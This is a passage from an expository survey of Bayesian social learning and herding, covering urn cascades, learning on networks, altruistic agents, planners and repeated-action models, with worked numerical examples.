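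In the urn example, suppose each student receives a prize of one for a correct guess, plus a private bonus for saying blue that is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If she believes blue has probability *p*, she says blue when her bonus exceeds 1 − 2*p*, which happens with probability *p*. To onlookers who cannot see her bonus, she appears to be matching probabilities, as in the protocol of Arieli and colleagues, but she is maximizing her own expected payoff.

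At public odds of 4 to 1 for blue, where the ordinary class enters a cascade, a student here says blue with probability 0.815 if the majority is blue and 0.741 if it is yellow. Hearing blue raises the odds to 4.4, and hearing yellow cuts them to about 2.9. Learning continues, and nearly everyone guesses correctly as the class becomes certain. By a rough calculation, the doubt in a typical class shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The tastes must be strong enough, though, because if the bonus never exceeded half the prize in either direction, a cascade would begin once the public odds passed 6 to 1.

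Goeree and colleagues warn that, on its way to the truth, the public belief may strongly favour the wrong state for a long time and then shift suddenly.

Differences in taste can also prevent learning. Smith and Sørensen, in the same article as their theorem on unbounded signals, described confounded learning, in which the public belief settles at a point where agents can learn nothing more from the history, though they continue to split between the two actions. For example, some drivers at a fork are looking for a festival and others are trying to avoid it. Evidence that the festival is to the left makes the first group more likely to turn left and the second more likely to turn right. At some public belief the two effects may cancel, so that the same share of cars turns left wherever the festival is. Each driver still uses her own information, but later drivers can't infer any of it from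 the traffic. This cannot happen in the urn example, because stronger evidence for blue makes every student more inclined to say blue, whatever her bonus.

### More than two states

With several states and actions, the natural extension of unbounded signals is to require that, for every state, some signal could make an agent nearly certain of it. Some familiar kinds of signal don't meet this requirement. Suppose the acidity of a valley's soil is 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, and each farmer's measurement is normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. A very low reading makes a farmer nearly certain of 1 and a very high one nearly certain of 3, but no reading raises the probability of 2 above about 45 per cent.

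The farmers may still learn. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that a weaker condition, which they call excludability, is sufficient for learning. It depends jointly on preferences and information, and it must hold for every pair of actions. If an agent's starting belief gives some weight to the states where the first action is better, a signal must be able to make her nearly certain that she is in one of those states rather than one where the second is better. Agents can then always abandon a wrong action, even if no signal identifies the right one.

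Suppose there are three crops, one for each acidity level, and a farmer's loss is the squared distance between the crop's ideal level and the true one. If the true level is 2 and everyone is planting crop 1, a farmer who gets a high enough reading can rule out level 1 and switch. If everyone is planting crop 3, a farmer can rule out level 3 with a low enough reading and switch. Neither farmer needs a reading that singles out level 2. Kartik and colleagues show that this works more generally when the states lie on a line, the advantage of one action over another changes sign at most once along it, and signals can be arbitrarily convincing in each direction.

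In another example, the measurements are the same but the crops are different. One crop thrives only at level 2, and the other thrives at levels 1 and 3 but fails at 2. If the initial probabilities are 45, 10 and 45 per cent, no reading raises the probability of level 2 above about 16 per cent. Every farmer plants the second crop, even if the true level is 2, and nobody learns anything.

Agents can also settle on the right action without ever becoming sure that it is right. In *Learning about Informativeness*, Huang (2024) supposed that all signals come from one source, which may be pure noise. Each agent still acts as if her signal were informative, because she has no better guide if it is noise. If the source is informative and its signals are unbounded, the agents eventually settle on the right action. Whether an outside observer can tell that the source is informative depends on how the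 signals would be distributed if they were noise.

In one of Huang's examples, informative signals are normal with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1, and noise is normal with mean 0. If the noise has a variance above 1, extreme draws eventually break every consensus, so a lasting consensus proves that the source is informative. If the variance is below 1, a lasting consensus forms whether or not the source is informative, so it doesn't show which is the case. In another of Huang's examples, noise always falls within a narrow interval around zero. Almost every agent with an informative source then draws a signal outside the interval and knows that the source is informative, but someone who watches only their actions never finds out.

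### Do arbitrarily strong signals exist?

One objection to assuming unbounded signals is that much real evidence comes in a few coarse grades, such as the exam marks and a friend's one-word verdict on a film that Bikhchandani and colleagues mention. If only finitely many signals are possible, they can be unbounded only if some of them reveal the state outright. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply that no data could distinguish a world in which overwhelming signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur, so economists may choose whichever assumption is convenient.

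The two assumptions differ less than the theorem suggests. If the strongest signals move the odds by a factor of *B* in either direction, the public odds cannot settle below *B* to 1, so a herd is wrong with probability at most 1/(1 + *B*). The earlier argument showed that this probability is at least 1/(1 + *B*²). If *B* is 1,000, the chance of a wrong herd is between about one in a million and one in a thousand. For most purposes, the useful question is how strong the best evidence is and how often people receive it.

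A more damaging difficulty is that evidence usually costs something to obtain. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even a small cost eventually stops agents from acquiring signals, whether or not the signals are bounded. In the uniform case, a signal raises an agent's chance of being right by *x*², where *x* is the public doubt. If a signal costs one hundredth of the prize for a correct choice, nobody buys one once the doubt is below 10 per cent. Five identical choices at the start of the queue reduce the doubt to 1/12. Everyone afterwards copies them without buying a signal, and one such herd in twelve is wrong.

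## Selfish agents who see only some of their predecessors

An agent who sees none of her predecessors follows her own signal because it is the best guide she has, so her action gives new evidence to anyone who sees it later. If enough agents are in this position, selfish agents can learn the truth even from weak signals.

In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2008, final version 2011), Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues worked out when selfish agents who see only some of their predecessors reach the truth. In their model, agent *n* sees the actions of a set of earlier agents, called her neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood is drawn at random, independently of the state, the signals and the other neighbourhoods. All agents know the probabilities, but only agent *n* knows whom she sees. The ordinary queue is the special case in which every neighbourhood contains all predecessors.

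A neighbourhood is nonpersuasive if, whatever actions the agent sees in it, some signal could still make her choose either action. The empty neighbourhood is always nonpersuasive, and larger ones may be too. Suppose signals are bounded as before, with a likelihood ratio between 1/3 and 3. If an agent sees only that agent 1 chose 1, the odds in favour of 1 are 5 to 3. If she also sees that agent 2, who saw agent 1, made the same choice, the odds are 15 to 7. With these signals, even a long run of matching actions never brings the odds to 3 to 1, so any fixed group of agents at the start of the sequence is nonpersuasive.

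Suppose that with probability *r*(*n*) agent *n* has a nonpersuasive neighbourhood from some finite list, and otherwise sees all predecessors. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that asymptotic learning occurs in equilibrium if *r*(*n*) tends to zero while the sum *r*(1) + *r*(2) + … is infinite. This holds however weak the signals are, as long as they carry some information.

### The urn when student *n* sees nobody with probability 1/*n*

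Suppose student *n* in the urn experiment sees no earlier guesses with probability 1/*n* and all of them otherwise. Later students can't tell which of their predecessors saw none.

Every student still does what is best for her. An isolated student learns nothing about the urn from being isolated, so she announces her draw, which is right with probability 2/3, rather than the other colour, which is right with probability 1/3. A student who sees the history follows the same rule as in the ordinary queue and announces her draw unless the public odds favour one colour by more than 2 to 1, in which case she announces that colour.

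The difference is in what others can infer. After two blue guesses, the public odds are 4 to 1, as before. The third student is isolated with probability 1/3, so she guesses yellow with probability 1/9 if the majority is blue and 2/9 if it is yellow. A yellow guess therefore halves the odds, as a yellow draw shown to everyone would, while a blue guess multiplies them by 8/7. In general, a blue guess by student *n* during a blue cascade multiplies the odds by (3*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 2).

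| Blue guesses in a row from the start | Public odds of blue | Chance that the next student is right if she sees them | Public odds if she says yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 6.8 to 1 | 87% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 100 | 15 to 1 | 94% | 7.3 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 16 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 317 to 1 | 99.7% | 158 to 1 |

A wrong cascade cannot last here. In a wrong blue cascade, student *n* says yellow with probability 2/(3*n*). These probabilities sum to infinity, so dissenters keep arriving. Each one halves the odds on blue, so the public belief cannot settle at any finite odds. By the same martingale argument as for unbounded signals, it must converge to certainty of the right colour. The chance of being isolated shrinks, so almost every late student sees the history and guesses correctly. The general proof follows the same steps, with a lower bound on how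 far each dissent moves the public belief.

This queue behaves exactly like one that follows the randomised rule that Peres and colleagues analysed. As *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) notes, rational agents who see no history reveal their signals anyway, so isolation can replace the instruction to reveal them. The earlier figures on speed also apply here, so an isolation probability of about 35/*n* works far better than 1/*n*. The isolated students lose as much accuracy as the obedient ones did. After a thousand blue guesses, seeing the history would raise a student's chance of being right from 67 to 97 per cent, but an isolated student can't choose to see it.

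But learning is still not efficient. Among the first million students, the isolated ones alone account for about five mistakes, and the expected number of their mistakes grows without bound as the queue gets longer.

### Too much influence and too little isolation

As with the revealing agents earlier, an isolation probability of 1/*n*² is too small, because isolated students eventually stop appearing. If the probability is a constant *q*, the students who see the history learn the truth, but the isolated ones keep making mistakes, so the error rate settles at *q*/3.

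Asymptotic learning also fails with a fixed list of isolated agents. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a queue in which only the agents in prime-numbered positions see nobody. In the urn example, each of these agents is wrong with probability 1/3, so the error probability of agent *n* does not converge to zero, which asymptotic learning would require. The share of wrong guesses still goes to zero, because primes become rarer along the queue and everyone else sees a growing number of guesses that they know match the guessers' own draws.

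A more serious failure occurs when too many agents get all their information about others from a few early agents. Acemoglu and colleagues call a finite group excessively influential if infinitely many agents each have at least some fixed positive probability of seeing nobody outside it. A network without such a group has expanding observations, which means that for every number *K*, the probability that agent *n* sees nobody from position *K* onwards tends to zero as *n* grows. Without expanding observations, learning fails even with unbounded signals, because infinitely many agents must rely on a few early actions and their own single signal.

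Suppose agent *n* sees each predecessor independently with probability 1/(*n* − 1)^*C*. If *C* is 1, she sees one person on average and has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing nobody, however late she acts, so learning fails. It also fails for any larger *C*. If signals are unbounded, learning succeeds for any *C* below 1. When *C* is 1/2, for example, the millionth agent sees about a thousand people.

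Learning from bounded signals can fail even in networks with expanding observations. Suppose each student in the urn example sees only the guess just before hers. The first student's guess is right with odds of 2 to 1, the same as the second student's own draw, so the second student follows her draw and is no more reliable than the first. Every later student is in the same position, so the error rate stays at 1/3. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that with bounded signals learning always fails if nobody sees more than one predecessor.

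Learning also fails if everyone sees a fixed number of randomly chosen predecessors. Suppose each agent sees three, and that agents do eventually learn the truth. Three matching actions by late agents would then be almost conclusive, and no bounded signal could outweigh them. From some point on, anyone who saw three 1s would choose 1. But even in state 0, there is a positive probability that everyone before that point chooses 1. Every later agent would then see three 1s and choose 1 too, which contradicts the assumption that agents learn. Limiting how many predecessors agents see is therefore not enough for learning. Some agents must see so little that they still use their signals, and such agents must keep appearing.

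### Networks with strong signals

When signals are unbounded, expanding observations are sufficient for learning in every equilibrium. The proof by Acemoglu and colleagues relies on their strong improvement principle. An agent can always copy the most reliable person she sees, and with an unbounded signal she can sometimes do better by going against his choice.

In the earlier example with uniform private beliefs, an agent who sees one predecessor with error probability *e* has an error probability of *e*(1 − *e*). In a chain where each agent sees only the one before her, the error probability falls from 1/4 to 3/16 and then to about 0.152, and the hundredth agent is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The gain of *e*² shrinks along the chain but is zero only when no errors remain. An agent who sees several predecessors does at least as well as if she used only the most reliable of them.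 Expanding observations ensure that the person she learns from is usually late in the sequence, so the gains accumulate. The theorem on many states and actions in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* also covers agents who see only part of the past, under the same condition on the network.

Prominent agents don't prevent eventual learning in this setting. Everyone may see agent 1, for example, as long as each also sees one randomly chosen predecessor. Agents know whose action they are looking at, so they can discount agent 1's action because it has influenced everybody. In a 1998 model by Smith and Sørensen, agents don't know whom they have sampled, and learning fails if some agent appears too often in the samples.

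The inferences can be demanding, though, and it is hard to imagine many people making them about their neighbours. Suppose agents 2 to 7 see only agent 1, agent 8 sees all seven, and private beliefs are again uniform. Agent 1 and three of the next six choose 0, and the other three choose 1. Although four of the seven chose 0, agent 8 should believe with probability 96 per cent that the state is 1. The three who contradicted agent 1 must have had strong signals, whereas those who agreed with him may have had weak ones. If agent 1 had chosen 1 and the others had acted as before, the probability of state 1 would be only 4 per cent.

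### Uncertain positions and blurred histories

People often don't know how many others have chosen before them. Monzón and Rapp showed in 2014 that this does not by itself prevent learning. Their agents may know nothing about their own position or the positions of the people they sample. With unbounded signals, they still learn the truth if the sampling rule meets a stationarity condition. With bounded signals, the guarantee is weaker than learning the truth: they eventually do at least as well as someone who had the strongest possible signal and saw nobody.

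Agents may also see a blurred version of many actions, as when a shopper learns which of two books sold more copies last week but not by how much. *Social learning through coarse signals of others' actions* (Xu, 2025) shows that cohorts who receive such coarse signals about earlier cohorts learn asymptotically if and only if a condition called separability holds. The condition depends on both the payoffs and the information, and only unbounded private signals can meet it. Even unbounded signals may not be enough if the coarse signals hide the wrong details, because learning can then be confounded, with agents choosing different actions forever. Agents in the urn queue above learn even from bounded signals, so blurring everyone's view of the past is no substitute for leaving a few people without any view.

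### When looking is a choice

In the models so far, whom each agent sees is random. *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (Song, 2018) lets agents choose. Each agent receives her signal first and may then pay a fixed cost to see the actions of predecessors she picks, up to some maximum number. If the cost is zero and signals are unbounded, asymptotic learning occurs in every equilibrium. Self-interested agents choose to see somebody recent, so the network has expanding observations.

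If looking at predecessors has a positive cost, an agent who is right with probability *p* on her own signal won't look when the cost exceeds 1 − *p*, the most she can gain from learning the truth. If some signals are strong enough to stop agents from looking, asymptotic learning is impossible, because those who don't look keep making mistakes. The best possible outcome is then that everyone who looks learns the truth in the limit, which Song calls maximal learning. It occurs if and only if the number of predecessors an agent may see grows without bound. Seeing one recent agent is no longer enough, because he may have chosen not to look and been wrong.

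A cost of looking at predecessors' choices can nevertheless make agents more accurate overall. Take the bounded signals with likelihood ratios between 1/3 and 3, for which private beliefs are spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4. If everyone sees the whole history for free, the herd is wrong with probability 1/4. Now suppose looking costs 0.3 and a correct choice is worth 1. In the long run, the fifth of agents whose signals make them more than 70 per cent confident don't look. They are wrong 27.5 per cent of the time, but their actions keep the history informative, so those who look are almost always right. The overall error rate falls from 25 to 5.5 per cent. But agents are worse off on average, because four in five pay to look. Their average payoff after this cost is about 0.705, compared with 0.75 when looking is free.

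The same example shows that it is hard to get exactly the right amount of isolation when agents choose whether to look at their predecessors. If the fee for looking is below 1/4, everyone looks once the history is reliable enough, and no new evidence arrives. If the fee is above 1/4, a fixed share of agents never look and keep making mistakes. Only a fee that settled at exactly 1/4 could let the share who don't look shrink to zero while dissenters kept appearing.

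Agents may also keep using their signals if they want to act like their friends. *Social Learning with Coordination Motives* (Song, 2015) considers communities whose members share one signal and gain from acting alike. If a community is large enough, its members may all follow their signal when it falls within a certain range, even if the history points the other way, because each expects the others to do so and wants to match them. Later communities can then learn the truth, and if that range is small, agents are right with a probability close to one even with bounded signals. But this is one of several equilibria. In the one Song selects by risk dominance, a standard criterion, every agent tries to match the state, and larger communities learn no better than single agents when agents cannot choose whom they see.

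The theorem on nonpersuasive neighbourhoods gives a setting in which selfish agents with weak signals learn asymptotically in equilibrium, as Cheng and colleagues asked. But this is harder to call natural coordination, because the agents do not create the pattern of isolation and each isolated agent would gladly escape it. A planner might create the pattern deliberately, but without a planner, nothing in the agents' motives makes isolation become less common at a suitable rate.

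Approximate success needs much less luck. If a constant one student in ten sees nobody and the rest see everything, the long-run error rate in the urn example is 3.3 per cent, against 20 per cent when everyone sees everything. Isolating some students lowers the error rate as long as they make up less than 60 per cent of the population, so the share doesn't need to be finely tuned.

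## Agents who care about those who come after them

Isolated agents inform their successors only because they have nothing to copy. Agents who see the whole history might inform their successors willingly if they cared enough about them. If selfishness causes the failure to learn, removing it should allow agents to learn.

Drakopoulos and colleagues removed it by letting each agent count her successors' correct choices as well as her own. Agent *n* maximises the expected value of

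(1 if agent *n* is right) + δ × (1 if agent *n* + 1 is right) + δ² × (1 if agent *n* + 2 is right) + …

The discount factor δ is at least zero and below one. An agent with δ = 0 is selfish. At δ = 0.9, her successors together count δ/(1 − δ) = 9 times as much as she does, and at δ = 0.99 they count 99 times as much. Signals are bounded, and each agent sees the last *K* actions. The equilibrium can no longer be solved one agent at a time, starting with the first, because each agent must now predict how her successors will respond to her action.

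The result is negative. Asymptotic learning fails in every equilibrium, for every *K* and every δ below one.

### Why learning would undo itself

Suppose that some equilibrium led to asymptotic learning. Late agents would then almost always be right, so a late agent who saw *K* 1s in a row would be nearly certain that the state was 1. Because her own signal is bounded, it could hardly change her mind.

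If she chooses 1, her successors also see only 1s. If agents are learning, switches away from such a run must become very rare, so the next agents will almost certainly choose 1 too, for as long as their success matters much to her. Her payoff is then close to the maximum, 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If she chooses 0, she is almost certainly wrong. Even if all her successors were right, she could expect little more than δ/(1 − δ), which is one less than the maximum, so she chooses 1 whatever her signal.

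From some point in the queue onwards, then, anyone who sees *K* 1s chooses 1. The next agent also sees *K* 1s and does the same, so the run never ends. Such a run is sure to occur eventually in state 1, as is a run of 0s in state 0, so every queue would settle permanently on the right action. No set of rules can achieve this almost sure learning with bounded signals, so the equilibrium cannot exist.

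The more often a crowd is right, the less an altruist can improve its choices. Suppose δ is 0.999 and the crowd is right with probability 0.9999. An agent who goes against the crowd gives up almost one correct choice in expectation. Even if her dissent led every successor to choose correctly, it would help them only if the crowd was wrong, which has a probability of 0.0001. Her successors' choices have a total discounted weight of 999, so the expected gain would be at most 0.0001 × 999, or about 0.1.

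### How long a patient planner would go on learning

The theorem shows that mistakes never die out, but not how common they are. Smith and Sørensen (2005), in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, studied agents who have the same objective and see the whole history. They call an equilibrium among these agents a team equilibrium and compare it with the choice of a planner who maximises the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs. The planner sees actions but not signals, and tells each agent how to turn her signal into an action.

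The planner's best policy is a team equilibrium. An agent who departs from it changes only her own action and later ones, and she gives these the same relative weights as the planner does. The planner would therefore already have made any change that was an improvement for her. Drakopoulos and colleagues contrast the agents in their theorem with a designer who can impose learning, but a designer who discounted the future as those agents do would not want to impose it.

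Tian (2016) describes the planner's policy in *Essays in Informational Economics*, in a chapter written with Smith and Sørensen. With bounded signals, the cascade sets shrink as δ rises. As δ approaches one, they contract to the two points of certainty, and the chance of a wrong herd goes to zero. For any δ below one, however, a herd begins with probability one and may be wrong. In the published version of the chapter, *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) conclude that herding should still occur, but less readily.

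In the urn example, selfish students start to copy when one colour leads by two guesses. A planner compares letting them copy with having one more student announce her draw, which makes her own guess less accurate but may make the herd that follows more likely to be right. Solving this problem for each possible lead gives the following policy.

| Discount factor | Lead at which copying begins | Chance that the herd is wrong |
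|---|---|---|
| below 0.801 | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.801 to 0.928 | 3 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.928 to 0.968 | 4 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.968 to 0.985 | 5 | 1 in 33 |

Mild altruism changes nothing here, because the planner wants another draw only once successors together count for about four times as much as the student herself. At a discount factor of 0.99, the planner waits for a lead of six, and one herd in 65 is wrong.

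A short calculation shows why the cascade sets cannot vanish. Let *x* be the probability that the crowd is wrong, as judged by an agent who has just received a contrary signal. Going against the crowd lowers her own chance of being right by 1 − 2*x*. At best, it makes all her successors right when the crowd is wrong, a gain of *x*δ/(1 − δ). This gain can match or exceed her loss only if the odds in the crowd's favour, after her signal, are at most 1/(1 − δ) to 1. If no signal can move the odds by more than a factor of *B*, the planner lets everyone copy once the public odds exceed *B*/(1 − δ). The herd is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + *B*²/(1 − δ)). For selfish agents, with δ = 0, this is the bound of 1/(1 + *B*²) found earlier.

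In their 2005 paper, Smith and Sørensen attribute herds to the small number of available actions rather than to selfishness. This is only half the explanation, because agents following the doubling-block protocol also have just two actions and still reach the truth. To do so, they must keep making sacrifices forever, even to reduce an error rate that is already tiny, and a planner who discounts the future eventually decides these sacrifices aren't worthwhile. The shortage of actions matters because it means agents must sacrifice something to reveal their signals, which they wouldn't have to do if they could announce a probability.

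With so few actions, a planner may use them as a code. An option that is slightly worse than another in every state can be worth taking now and then, because it gives agents one more signal to send. In an example that Smith and Sørensen computed for δ = 0.95, at some public beliefs agents with stronger evidence for one state should even take the action that suits the other. Low private beliefs are rare in the example, so using the action that is worse at the time to signal them loses less payoff. Tian shows that with two actions this reversal cannot happen if δ is below 0.5.

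### Leaning against popular opinion

A planner also changes what agents do before a herd begins. Tian illustrates this with a professor and a student. Both start from the same public belief, and each receives a signal of the kind used earlier, with private beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The professor acts first, and the student sees his action but not his signal before choosing. The professor cares only about whether the student is right.

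If the student's belief in state 1 is *p* before she sees her signal, she will be right with probability 1 − *p* + *p*². Her expected probability of being right is therefore 1 − π + π², where π is the public belief, plus the variance of *p*. The professor should choose the cutoff between his two actions that maximizes this variance. He does this by taking action 1 only if his odds of state 1, after seeing his signal, exceed the square root of the public odds.

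Suppose the public belief is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The professor then needs a belief of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, to take the popular action, whereas a selfish professor needs only 1/2. A selfish professor therefore goes against the public only on contrary evidence of at least 4 to 1, while this professor does so on evidence of 2 to 1.

| | Selfish professor | Professor who cares only about the student |
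|---|---|---|
| Belief needed for the popular action | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| How often he takes the unpopular action | 10.4% | 20% |
| Student's belief after the popular action | 0.857 | 0.889 |
| Student's belief after the unpopular action | 0.308 | 0.444 |
| Professor is right | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Student is right | 86.8% | 87.2% |

When a professor cares about the student who follows him, his dissent is weaker evidence than a selfish professor's, but he dissents about twice as often, and his agreement is stronger evidence because he agrees less readily. This raises the student's accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point and lowers his own by 1.8 points. If he valued each student's accuracy as much as his own, dissenting this often would be worthwhile only if six or more such students were watching.

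The cutoff also rises with the public belief. When the public belief is 0.9, he needs a belief of 3/4 to take the popular action. Smith and colleagues call such behaviour contrarian and prove it is efficient throughout an infinite queue if the logarithm of the signals' likelihood ratio has a log-concave density. The signals in this example meet the condition, but draws from an urn do not. Some people seem inclined to act this way without prompting. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, report that when the incentive to herd was moderately weak, laboratory subjects contradicted their own evidence less often if later subjects would see their choices.

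### A herd that altruists cannot leave

The planner's optimum is the best team equilibrium, but not the only one. Tian points out that altruists can also be stuck in the selfish herd. In the urn example with δ = 0.9, the planner would want the third student to announce her draw after two blue guesses. But suppose everyone after her expects her to say blue whatever she draws, and would infer nothing from a yellow guess. If she draws yellow and says so, she is probably wrong and teaches nobody anything, so she does better to say blue, as they expect.

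Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with collective preferences*, proved a much broader result of this kind. In their model, it is always an equilibrium for agents to behave as if each cared only about her own action, so the usual herds form. Agents may care about any of the others' choices, in any proportion, as long as nobody prefers that someone else choose wrongly and there is one level of belief at which everyone is indifferent about every action, her own and other people's. Signals take two values and are equally accurate for everyone. The result covers a voter who wants the better candidate to win, a donor who wants money to reach the better project, and a person who cares only about certain friends in the queue. It excludes people who like conformity for its own sake.

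Agents understandably don't break out of a herd that others will not reconsider, but what they do before it starts is more surprising. Suppose the first student has said blue and the second has also drawn blue. If the second says blue, a herd begins. She might prefer to say yellow so that later students' guesses keep revealing what they drew.

But her successors would assume that her yellow guess matched her draw. They would start a yellow herd once yellow guesses led by two, and because one of those guesses was false, the draws would then be evenly split. So even the guesses most favourable to yellow would leave her thinking the two colours equally likely. Saying blue can only move later guesses towards blue, which is never worse for her and usually better. Students far down the queue would be right with probability 4/5 whichever she said. By lying she would make her own guess less likely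 to be right and leave the next few students relying on weak evidence again, for no lasting gain. Ali and Kartik's general proof uses a similar argument, though it takes much more work to allow for agents who care only about the cases in which their own action makes a difference.

The theorem does not require discounting, so it covers the case of a million students who care only about getting as many of the million guesses right as possible. The ordinary cascade is still an equilibrium, with 200,000 wrong guesses on average. If the first 200 students announced their own draws and the rest followed the majority, fewer than 70 guesses would be wrong on average. The best possible plan does at least that well, and it is also an equilibrium because everyone has the same goal. When these students end up in the cascade, the cause is a lack of coordination, which better motives would not fix.

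It is unclear how far this pessimism extends. Ali and Kartik describe only one equilibrium, and they would not expect it always to survive if some signals were more accurate than others. The professor example shows how it could fail. An agent whose evidence leaves her almost undecided loses almost nothing by going against the crowd, and she will do so if others are still paying attention. In 2000, Dekel and Piccione showed that simple sequential elections have other equilibria, in which voters ignore earlier votes and a large electorate chooses correctly. Luo and Wolitzky's model, where agents act repeatedly, also has both good and bad equilibria.

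### When only the long run counts

The theorem of Drakopoulos and colleagues depends on discounting. To see what happens without it in an infinite queue, suppose each agent cares only about the long-run average, meaning the expected share of correct choices as the queue grows without limit. The argument that follows is not taken from the literature.

If a protocol leads to asymptotic learning with signals like those from the urn, the expected share of mistakes among the first *n* agents tends to zero. This remains true given what any agent knows when she acts, because conditioning on information that had probability *q* multiplies the later error probabilities by at most 1/*q*. An agent who obeys therefore expects a long-run average of one, the highest possible, so she has no reason to disobey and the protocol is an equilibrium.

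But she has no reason to obey the protocol either. Her own guess does not affect the long-run average, and in the doubling-block protocol later signals soon outweigh a false one. For the same reason, many other outcomes are equilibria, including the ordinary cascade and one in which every student says blue whatever she draws. The latter gives an average of 1/2, which no single student can change. Banerjee used the long-run average to show that herding is inefficient. Smith and Sørensen raise a related objection, that this average puts no weight on anyone's current payoff.

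The equilibrium also breaks down if each agent gives even a tiny weight to her own guess alongside the long-run average. A late revealing agent whose signal contradicts the crowd can then raise her payoff by copying the crowd, since this improves her own chance of being right and does not change the average. Every later revealing agent has the same incentive to copy.

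## Agents who act repeatedly and watch one another

An agent who acts only once gains nothing from what others learn from her. If she acts repeatedly, the people she informs may later make choices that inform her, and she can correct her earlier mistakes. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, showed that on suitable networks, selfish, forward-looking agents in this position learn the truth from bounded signals in every equilibrium.

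In their model, each agent receives only one private signal, at the start. In every round, all agents simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and each then sees what her neighbours in the network chose. A correct choice gives a payoff of one in that round, and agents discount later rounds by a factor δ. They don't observe their payoffs. Mossel and colleagues give the example of parents who decide each night whether to lay a baby on its back or its stomach. They see what other parents do but get no direct evidence of which is healthier.

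An agent learns if, from some round on, she always chooses correctly. The two states are equally likely, and private beliefs must vary continuously so that agents are never indifferent. The earlier bounded signals, with private beliefs spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4, satisfy this continuity condition, but draws from the urn do not.

### Egalitarian networks

Mossel and colleagues call a network egalitarian if it meets two conditions for some fixed numbers *d* and *L*. Nobody watches more than *d* others, and whenever one agent watches another, a chain of at most *L* observations leads back from the watched agent to the watcher. In an infinite connected network of this kind, all agents learn with probability one in every equilibrium. In a finite one, the probability that all of them learn approaches one as the network grows, with *d*, *L*, δ and the signal distribution held fixed.

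The idea of the proof is easiest to see on an infinite grid where everyone watches her four neighbours and follows the same strategy. Neighbours must eventually choose the same action. An agent can always copy a neighbour, so if the two settled on different actions, she would have to find both equally good, and continuous signals rule this out.

Since all positions on the grid are alike, everyone settles equally fast on average. There is therefore a round *T* by which any given agent has settled with probability 99 per cent. Information travels one step per round, so two agents more than 2*T* steps apart share no evidence by then, and their actions are independent given the state. But they have almost certainly settled on the same action, so their actions differ with probability at most about 2 per cent. If each chooses 1 with probability *p* in a given state, their actions differ with probability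 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p* must be below about 1 per cent or above about 99 per cent.

Choosing a later *T* brings *p* arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the consensus depends only on the state. The consensus must therefore be always 0, always 1, always wrong or always right. Only the last is possible in equilibrium, because in the other three cases agents are right at most half the time, and any agent could do better by following her own signal. This argument holds even without strong signals.

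Other egalitarian networks lack this symmetry, but the network around any agent approximately matches one of finitely many patterns. Mossel and colleagues use this to show that some agents accumulate many nearly independent estimates of the state. A finite group of agents largely determines the eventual consensus. Someone far from that group first learns from her own surroundings and later observes the consensus, which gives her another nearly independent estimate. If the consensus could be wrong, an agent with enough such estimates could combine them into a better guess. But the consensus is already the best guess she can make from everything she ever sees, so it must be right.

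The method gives no estimate of how large the network must be or how long learning takes. It also assumes that everyone knows the whole network and can make very complicated inferences. Mossel and colleagues present their results as benchmarks rather than predictions.

### The royal family and the mad king

Two examples show what can go wrong when either condition fails. In the first, the members of a royal family of fixed size all watch one another. The public stands in a long line, and each person in it watches her next-door neighbours and all the royals. One royal watches one member of the public. Nobody watches too many others, but most of the public can influence the royals only through a very long chain of neighbours.

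In the first round everyone follows her own signal. Nobody has a reason to delay or mislead, because the royal family is large enough, given the agents' patience, that everyone expects to be nearly certain after seeing its first choices. If all the royals are wrong, their unanimous choice outweighs the few other signals that any member of the public can see, and everyone copies it forever. With ten royals whose signals are each right three times in four, this happens about once in a million cases. A larger public doesn't make it any rarer, because nobody sees enough of the public's first choices to combine the signals they reveal.

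In the mad king's network, all watching is mutual, but one agent watches an unlimited number of others. The king is linked to a regent, a small court and the people. The regent is also linked to a much larger bureaucracy. Courtiers and people see only the king, and bureaucrats see only the regent. Mossel and colleagues constructed an equilibrium for this network.

| Round | Regent | King | Each of the people |
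|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | follows his signal | follows his signal | chooses 0 whatever her signal |
| 2 | uses the bureaucrats' first choices | uses the courtiers' first choices | chooses 0 again |
| 3 | repeats his choice | copies the regent's last choice | copies the king's last choice |
| 4 onwards | repeats his choice | repeats his choice | copies the king |

The people obey because, if any of them chooses 1 in the first two rounds, the king will choose 1 forever and they will learn nothing more from him. Suppose δ is 0.999, so that all rounds together count about a thousand times as much as the first. Someone who disobeys learns little more than the court's verdict. If that verdict is wrong one time in a hundred, she loses about ten correct choices by never hearing from the bureaucracy, but at most three by obeying. So everyone obeys, and the people's signals are lost. The consensus is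 then wrong whenever the bureaucracy's evidence is misleading, however many people there are.

Myopic people, who care only about the current round, would ignore the threat. They would follow their signals in round 1, the king would see all their choices, and with high probability everyone would learn the truth. Patience makes people worse at learning because they value the king's information enough to suppress their own in exchange for it.

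Mossel and colleagues could not determine whether this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires agents to act in their own interest even after someone departs from the expected play. They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't require the king to be willing to carry out his threat. They suspect he wouldn't be, since he would have to keep choosing 1 even when the regent's choice indicated 0. They also did not find a simple description of all the networks on which agents learn.

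### When patience leads agents to reveal or hide their signals

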